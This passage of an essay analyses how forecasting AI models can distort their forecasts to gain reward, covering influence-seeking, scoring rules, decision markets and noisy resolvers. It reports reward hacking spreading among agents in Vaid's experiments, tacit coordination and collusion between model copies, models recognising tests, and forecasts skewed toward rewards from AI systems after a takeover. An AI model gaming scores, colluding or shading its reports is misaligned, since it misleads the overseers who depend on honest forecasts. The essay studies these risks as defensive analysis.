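Another approach is to fine forecasters for misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) assumes that an audit is more likely to catch a larger misreport. Adding the fine to a proper score reduces misreporting but doesn't eliminate it, because for very small misreports the expected fine shrinks with the square of the misreport, while the gain from influencing the outcome shrinks only in proportion to it. In the example with a 20% fixed point, an expected fine of twice the squared misreport moves the best report from 10% to 17.7%, and a larger fine would move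 it closer to 20%.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee minus the fine. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the outcome and does best by being honest. But Chan acknowledges that how to audit an algorithm is unclear. An auditor would need an independent idea of the right forecast, and for a question about 2040 this brings back the problem of a grader whom good prose can persuade. Chan also defines honesty as reporting the event's probability as it stands before publication, which is not always a fixed point. For example, a confident election forecast can lead the favourite's supporters to stay at home. In Chan's model of this effect, publishing a correct forecast of 80% lowers the favourite's chance of winning to 69%.

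Boeken and colleagues change the score itself. The expected Brier penalty combines the forecaster's error, (f − q)², with the event's own uncertainty, f(1 − f). Forecasters gain from influence by reducing the second part, so the remedy is to score only the first. If a developer publishes the same forecast for n similar banks and a share s of them fail, the penalty is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

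On average, this equals (f − q)². In the first bank example, it is zero for a forecast of 50% and 0.01 for a forecast of 0% or 100%, so the honest forecast again gets the best score.

The method needs at least two independent outcomes for each forecast. A treaty collapses only once, so it provides only one outcome. Outcomes for different banks may not be independent, because a single financial crisis could determine what happens to every bank in the sample.

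### Conditioning on the reader's response

Some questions have no fixed point. In *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (2026), a talk based on the same research, Boeken gives an example that fits an epidemic. The chance of a large outbreak is 80% if the government does nothing and 25% if it acts, and the government acts only if the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% makes the true probability 25%, and any other forecast makes it 80%, so every forecast is wrong.

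The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts, 80% if the government does nothing and 25% if it acts. Both are right whatever the government decides. Climate scientists similarly make separate temperature forecasts for different levels of emissions.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response that the question specifies. An early version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor choosing where to have lunch. Forecasts that specify only the restaurant can still influence what the professor orders there. A question about 2040 would have to specify the responses of many governments and companies over many years.

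### Lying about the option not taken

Conditional forecasts give a forecaster a new way to manipulate the outcome when the reader uses them to choose between options. Suppose a company asks Dana how likely each of two products is to succeed if launched, and then launches the one with the higher forecast. Product A has a 50% chance and product B has a 25% chance. If Dana is honest, the company launches A, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she claims that A has only a 20% chance, the company launches B, and her honest forecast for B gets an expected penalty of 0.1875. The company can't check her forecast for A because it never launches A.

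Boeken and colleagues adapted this example from Othman and Sandholm, who showed in 2010 that the problem is general. If a company always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead it to the right option.

The published version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a more serious case. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster seeking the best score would report exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care and 90% of them would die. If the hospital asked for conditional forecasts, the forecaster would get the best score by forecasting a risk of 90% without extra care and more than 90% with it. The care would then seem harmful, and the hospital would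 again withhold it.

Even the forecast for the chosen option can be wrong. Boeken's talk describes a reader who chooses the less predictable option when the forecasts are close to the truth and the more predictable one otherwise. If the true chances are 50% and 25%, honest forecasts get an expected penalty of 0.25, while forecasts of 40% for both get 0.21. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot prevent wrong forecasts from scoring better than honest ones if the reader may respond in any way.

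The company could give Dana a share of its profits, so that she wants it to choose well. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small proper score also makes her forecast for the chosen product honest. The score must not outweigh the difference in value between the products. Hudson objects that this requires decision makers to specify everything they value, which is much harder for a government than for a company that wants only profit.

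### Why decision markets need some randomness

A *decision market* runs a separate prediction market for each option and uses the prices to choose one. To keep traders honest, it must give every option some chance of being chosen and divide each score by that chance. Suppose the company launches the product with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If it launches the product with the lower forecast, it multiplies the score by ten. Dana's expected penalty is then the sum of her penalties for the two products, whichever one she makes look better. That sum is 0.4375 if she is honest and rises to 0.5275 if she lies about A.

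According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the exact probability that each option will be chosen, as long as they trust that every option has some chance.

To get honest forecasts, the company has to launch the worse product a tenth of the time. It could reduce that chance to 1%, but it would then have to multiply some scores by 100, so luck would affect rewards much more. A government also can't credibly promise to start a war 1% of the time to keep its forecasters honest. Hudson adds that training a model this way would take enormous amounts of data if some options had very small chances of being chosen.

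*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the randomness by scoring forecasters on something other than the outcome. Suppose the company has private evidence, such as an unpublished customer survey. Dana forecasts what the evidence shows, and the company scores her against that evidence whatever it later decides. The company can then always launch the product that looks best.

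Suppose each piece of evidence is right two-thirds of the time, and a product is equally likely to succeed or fail. If Dana's evidence is favourable, she gives a 56% chance (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) that the company's evidence is favourable too. The company can work out from that forecast that her evidence implies a 67% chance of success. A company without its own evidence could use evidence from an adviser who receives a share of the profits, or get evidence from two forecasters through peer prediction.

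In a simulation with evidence of this quality, three artificial forecasters and a company learned, over about five million rounds, to make decisions as good as those of a program that saw all the evidence. The company learned how to interpret the forecasts by seeing whether its choices succeeded, which a developer asking about 2040 could not do. The method also requires that the forecasters have independent evidence and don't collude, so it shares some weaknesses with peer prediction.

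### Scoring competing forecasters against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rules make forecasters compete, which removes the incentive to steer the decision. Each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the average score of the others. If one forecaster steers the decision towards a more predictable option, everyone's score improves by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

Suppose Dana and Eli both know the true chances for the two products, and the company averages their forecasts before choosing. If both are honest, each scores zero. If Dana says 20% for A while Eli stays honest, the average is 35%, still above the 25% for B, so the company launches A. Dana's penalty is 0.34 and Eli's is 0.25, so she scores −0.09, the difference between them. If both say 20% for A, the company launches B and each scores zero, but either of them could then gain 0.09 by telling the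 truth about A.

Hudson proves that with two forecasters, the company chooses the best option in every equilibrium. With more than two, the company can ignore all but the most favourable forecast for each option. Competition doesn't fully reward honesty about options that the company has no chance of choosing. To get honest forecasts for more options, the company can choose at random among those it considers acceptable, without risking a terrible one.

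The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose Eli knows nothing and says 50% for both products. Dana scores zero if the company launches A but gains 0.0625 if it launches B, because she knows more than Eli about B. She can get B launched by saying 20% for A and 25% for B, which makes the averages 35% and 37.5%. Using two copies of one model with the same information would reduce this problem.

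The forecasts must also be conditional. In the first bank example, suppose the newspaper publishes Dana's forecast but not Eli's, and Eli says 50%. Dana can publish 100%, which makes failure 90% likely. Her penalty is 0.10 and Eli's is 0.25, so she wins by moving the outcome away from his forecast. If Eli sees her forecast first, he says 90% and his penalty is 0.09, so Dana loses. Her best forecast is then 50%.

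Hudson tested joint scoring with small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated decision maker usually chose actions with favorable forecasts, and training rewarded the networks for influencing that choice. Without competition, the networks' forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but their accuracy across all actions eventually fell sharply and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving.

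### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't influence readers if nobody reads it before the question resolves. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal by Armstrong and O'Rorke to have AI systems forecast worlds that they can't influence. Developers could do this by sealing a random tenth of a model's forecasts, scoring only those, and publishing the rest. The model would still do best by being honest, provided it can't tell which forecasts are sealed.

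But the model would then be answering a slightly different question. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of failing if the newspaper prints nothing. The best sealed forecast is 30%, so the model would report that even when the newspaper publishes its forecast. Publication would then raise the probability to 34%. In the epidemic example, the model would report 80%, and the government's response would lower the probability to 25%. The forecast would be a good warning, but it would look badly wrong in a calibration test.

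Developers who want forecasts that remain right after publication could publish one of the model's attempts and reward only the others. The unpublished attempts can't affect the outcome, but rewarding them can teach the model to predict what happens after a forecast like theirs is published. If developers also rewarded the published attempt, subtracting the group's average reward wouldn't be enough, because that attempt could still increase its reward relative to the average by moving the outcome away from the other attempts' forecasts, as Dana did with Eli.

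Sealing a forecast also doesn't shorten the wait for the question to resolve. Developers would have to keep a forecast about 2040 secret until then, even if it warned of a disaster.

### Can training on the past teach a model to seek influence?

Most of the forecasting models described earlier trained on events that had already happened, so their forecasts couldn't change the outcomes. Training on live questions is riskier if anyone acts on the forecasts. A system like the one Han and colleagues built, which stores forecasts for a day before scoring them, avoids the problem as long as nobody acts on them in the meantime.

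But a model trained only on past events might still choose forecasts for their influence later. Suppose one model has learned to estimate probabilities, and another has learned to give the forecast with the highest expected score, including the effect of the forecast on the outcome. Forecasts can't affect past events, so f′(q) is zero there. The two models therefore give the same forecasts and get the same rewards, and training doesn't favor one over the other. Once a newspaper publishes their forecasts, the first model would give the bank a 50% chance of failing, and the second would give it 0% or 100%.

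Hudson lists this kind of generalization among four ways models could come to seek influence. Another is selection. A developer might try several models on live questions and keep the one with the best Brier score. In the bank example, a model that forecasts 100% scores better than one that forecasts 50%, even if neither has learned that its forecasts affect the outcome.

There is little evidence on how likely a model is to generalize this way. Training on past events directly reinforces estimating probabilities and gives a model no practice at influencing anyone. But a language model can reason about who will read its forecast, and the myopic fitness-seeker that Arun's recursive forecasting relies on would have a clear motive to do so, because it wants the reward itself.

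In Hudson's second experiment, the networks had already learned to manipulate the decision maker from a reward for influence. Removing that reward, which Hudson compares to training on historical data, made them manipulate less. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced manipulation faster and by a larger amount. Because the networks learned manipulation from the reward, the experiment doesn't show whether training on historical data could also produce it.

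Developers could test whether a model seeks influence by asking it the same question twice, saying once that the forecast will stay sealed and once that depositors will read it. An honest model might move from 30% when sealed to 50% when public, while one seeking influence would move to 0% or 100%. But a model that recognized the test would know that no depositor would see its answer, so it might have no reason to exaggerate.

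## How can a score rise without better forecasts?

A forecaster that can't influence an event may still be able to influence its own score. The forecasters it is scored against may share its mistakes, a contest may reward it for taking risks, or whoever resolves the question may get the answer wrong. When a question resolves years later, someone else may also control the scoring by the time the forecaster is rewarded.

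### Mistakes that models share

Several substitutes for the outcome treat agreement between forecasters as evidence. That evidence is weaker the more often the forecasters would agree on a wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

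Different models' forecasting errors also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. All three models gave too much probability to Yes. But part of the correlation doesn't come from shared mistakes, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who correctly say 50% about a coin flip always have identical errors.

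Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) avoided this problem in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by using questions with known right answers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula for correlated questions, the three judges were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent ones. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

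Copies of one model share even more of their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters. Three rounds of debate between the copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so a developer who measured only the spread would have thought the debate was making the estimates more accurate.

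Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, although the correlations between pairs implied only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on just 17 problems, but no way of choosing among the models' answers could have solved any of them.

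The obvious safeguard is to use models that make different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out worsened the combined forecast most because its forecasts differed more from the others'. Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

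Questions must resolve before a developer can tell which models make different mistakes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained a program on 160 resolved questions to combine forecasts from 15 models. On 94 later questions, its Brier score was 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. The program tended to rely most on models whose errors were unusual, and a model's accuracy made almost no difference to its weight. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so even the better combination was barely informative. A developer asking about 2040 would also have to assume that models whose errors differ on questions that resolve soon also make different errors on questions that resolve years later.

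### Learning a trick from a teammate

Models can also pick up reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, from one another as they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which are models that act by using tools. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

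Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' code and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat only partly protected other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

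Cheating partly carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the tests had accepted a cheat than afterwards. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

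Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may not apply to forecasting. But a shared record of forecasts and rewards would also show each model which forecasts receive the highest rewards, honest or not. Developers can withhold that record, collect all the forecasts before revealing any, and start each question in a new conversation.

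### Coordinating without a message

Separating models prevents them from copying one another, but they may still coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players succeed by independently choosing the same answer. The models often did as well as people, though people did clearly better on one of the two main sets of questions. Models from the same family coordinated especially well. Separated copies of a forecaster might therefore settle on the same conventional probability.

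Pairing forecasters at random makes it harder for a small group to profit from a private arrangement. In the multi-question mechanism described earlier, honest reports about coins earn 0.18 on average, while two people who both base their reports on the coins' serial numbers earn 0.5. If only one of the pair uses this trick and the other reports honestly, both earn 0. When an organiser pairs ten people at random, two who have agreed to use the trick will probably each be paired with an honest person and earn 0.

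| People using the trick | Average reward for one of them | What that person would earn by being honest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 |

Four people can gain from using the trick together, but two or three can't. Training can lead enough copies of one model to use it at the same time, because each update changes all of them. Random pairing therefore works best when the forecasters are different models trained separately.

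The pairing must also stay random. In simulations in *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), randomly assigning papers to reviewers protected better against collusion as the pool grew, but letting reviewers bid for papers removed that protection. Repeated contact is another risk. *PROVE* (2026) describes a game in which agents drift over many rounds towards accepting one another's claims without evidence, because this earns the most reward. Its remedy is to reward verified evidence. Developers could similarly reward a forecaster for citing articles that exist and support its claims, which they can check long before the questions resolve.

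### Prizes for the top few

Competition discourages collusion, but it can make forecasts worse if it rewards only the winners. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The best Brier score wins a single prize, and a random draw breaks ties. If everyone reports 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one forecaster reports 71% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 70%. The others then have a reason to report even higher numbers. Once nearly everyone reports 100%, a forecaster who reports 0% wins whenever the event doesn't happen.

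All ten people in the contest believe the probability is 70%, but they can reach an equilibrium in which seven report 100% and three report 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody can improve that chance by changing only their own report.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated more realistic contests. In one, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 less accurate rivals on five questions about numerical quantities. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters reached the top five most often when they chose 0% or 100% at random for the question closest to 50%. Honest skilled forecasters did worse than every other group, including the unskilled one.

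A developer creates a similar contest by rewarding a model's attempts according to their rank. In the earlier ceasefire example, four attempts forecast 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the right answer was 30%. If only the best-scoring attempt on each question earned a reward, the 10% attempt would win 70% of the time and the 30% attempt would never win. If first place earned 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0, the lowest forecast would still earn the most. The average rewards, from the lowest forecast to the highest, would be 2.1, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9. Training would push the forecasts towards zero. Rewarding the scores themselves avoids this, because a narrow win then counts for less than a large loss.

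The same problem arises when a developer trains many models and keeps the one with the best score on a few questions. The winner may just have made the luckiest extreme forecasts. Using more questions helps, though correlated questions would help less. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, the incentive to distort a single forecast became much smaller after about ten questions.

Forecasters can also improve their average score by choosing which questions to answer. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. A model that could decline questions would therefore learn to avoid uncertain ones. Developers can require an answer to every question or, as Sempere and Lawsen suggest, use the crowd's median wherever a forecaster gives none.

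When rewards depend on beating others, a forecaster can gain by making the others' forecasts worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe how someone could raise their relative score by creating puppet accounts that make bad forecasts. They also quote a leading Metaculus forecaster who had learned to share fewer comments, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. Hudson's joint scoring rules, which subtract the other forecasters' average score, could create the same incentives if forecasters were able to mislead one another or add participants.

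Sempere and Lawsen's remedies include scoring groups together and holding a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Developers training models have the simpler option of rewarding every forecaster with its full score, because training rewards don't come out of a limited budget as tournament prizes do.

### Who decides what happened?

Even a reward based on the outcome depends on someone recording the outcome correctly. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how UMA, the system Polymarket uses, resolves questions. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the answer stands. People dispute about 1.5% of proposals, and holders of UMA's tokens can then decide the answer by secret vote. Those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

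Since the vote decides which answer counts as correct, this penalty falls on voters who disagree with the majority. Voters therefore have a reason to vote as they expect others to, even if the evidence supports a different answer. Those who have also bet on the question have a further conflict of interest. Suppose a voter's contracts will pay $100,000 if the answer is Yes, and voting with the losing side costs $500. If their vote raises the chance of a Yes by one percentage point, it adds $1,000 to their expected payout, which is twice the possible penalty.

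UMA's designers set it up so that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it. But a voter may already own the tokens, and the possible gain can grow as people bet more money. The safest resolvers have no stake in the answer or in the forecaster's reward.

Language models can resolve questions cheaply without placing bets, but they make mistakes. Kota gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already resolved. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Having the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models gave confidently. The models' errors were correlated (0.53 to 0.69), which limited the benefit of voting. Accuracy was above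 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on cryptocurrency and companies. Newer models may do better.

Random mistakes by a resolver don't cancel out in training. If the resolver is wrong with probability e whatever the true answer, a forecaster that believes p gets the best expected score by reporting

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If 17% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the forecast with the best expected score for a 5% event is about 20%. Most of the recorded Yeses for such events would be mistakes, and the model would learn to predict them. Even a 2% error rate would raise the best-scoring forecast to 6.8%. Liu and Chen's correction for noisy reports of outcomes could remove this bias, but only if the developer knew the error rates.

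Kota suggests accepting the models' answer only when all three agree with high confidence. This covered 47% of the questions, and the answers were right 97.9% of the time. The models' vote was right on only about 71% of the rest, so people should resolve those. Discarding those questions instead could bring back the bias from scoring Yes and No unequally.

The resolver should also be a different model from the forecaster. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, and this overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, particularly those from the same company. If the forecaster and resolver misread a question in the same way, the forecaster is rewarded for the misreading.

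Developers can prevent many disputes by fixing the criteria before anyone forecasts. For a question about 2040, the criteria should name a source, a replacement in case that source disappears, and who will decide unclear cases. An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and can't see which forecasts would benefit. Developers should also recheck a random sample of undisputed answers, because if only forecasters who lost points could appeal, the corrections would favour whoever complained most.

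### Who will control the reward?

The reward for a distant forecast comes from whoever runs the scoring when the question resolves. A developer might change the rule, go out of business or lose control of its systems before then. Suppose the model thinks there is a probability c that the developer will score its forecast against the outcome as promised. Otherwise, it expects someone to reward it for being close to some other number, r. If both use squared error and the outcome doesn't affect who does the scoring, its best report is

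cp + (1 − c)r.

If the model believes an event is 30% likely, thinks the promise has an 80% chance of being kept, and otherwise expects a grader who favours 60%, it maximizes its expected score by reporting 36% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60%).

Arun limits recursive forecasting mainly to questions that will resolve while developers still control the rewards, because AI systems might take over the scoring. A model asked to forecast such a takeover could then do best by giving the answer those systems would reward. Suppose the model thinks a takeover has a 10% chance. The developer scores the forecast against 0 if there is no takeover, but the AI systems choose the rewards if there is one. If they also reward forecasts close to 0, the model's expected reward is highest when it reports 0%. If they instead reward forecasts close to 100% and make the rewards a hundred times larger, its expected reward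 is highest when it reports about 92%.

Ending the chain of forecasts just before a takeover isn't enough, because the last forecaster might expect its reward to arrive after the takeover and distort its answer accordingly. Earlier forecasters would then do best by predicting that distorted answer. Arun therefore suggests asking about measurable warning signs that would appear well beforehand, such as failures in the safeguards developers use to control AI systems.

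Developers can also lose control of the measurement behind the reward, even while they control the reward itself. Arun gives the example of asking which method of checking AI systems for hidden bad behaviour will prove most effective. Developers would test each method on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the forecaster would have an incentive to recommend whichever method did best on those models, even if that method missed real misbehaviour. The risk grows if developers train another system to make the forecasts look good, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements.

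The model must also believe that the promised scoring will take place. If it suspects that a question is only a test, it may write whatever it expects an immediate grader to like. Doubt does less harm if the model suspects only that it will get no reward, because the best forecast to report stays the same. The same is true when developers score a random tenth of the questions. Arun notes that the method might work almost as well if the model expects a reward only some of the time.

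Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to models. They could start with questions that resolve within weeks and show later models the promised rule, the outcomes and the rewards they actually gave. For long chains, they would also have to avoid rewarding forecasts in the interim for looking convincing, since the model would then have something to aim for other than the promised score.
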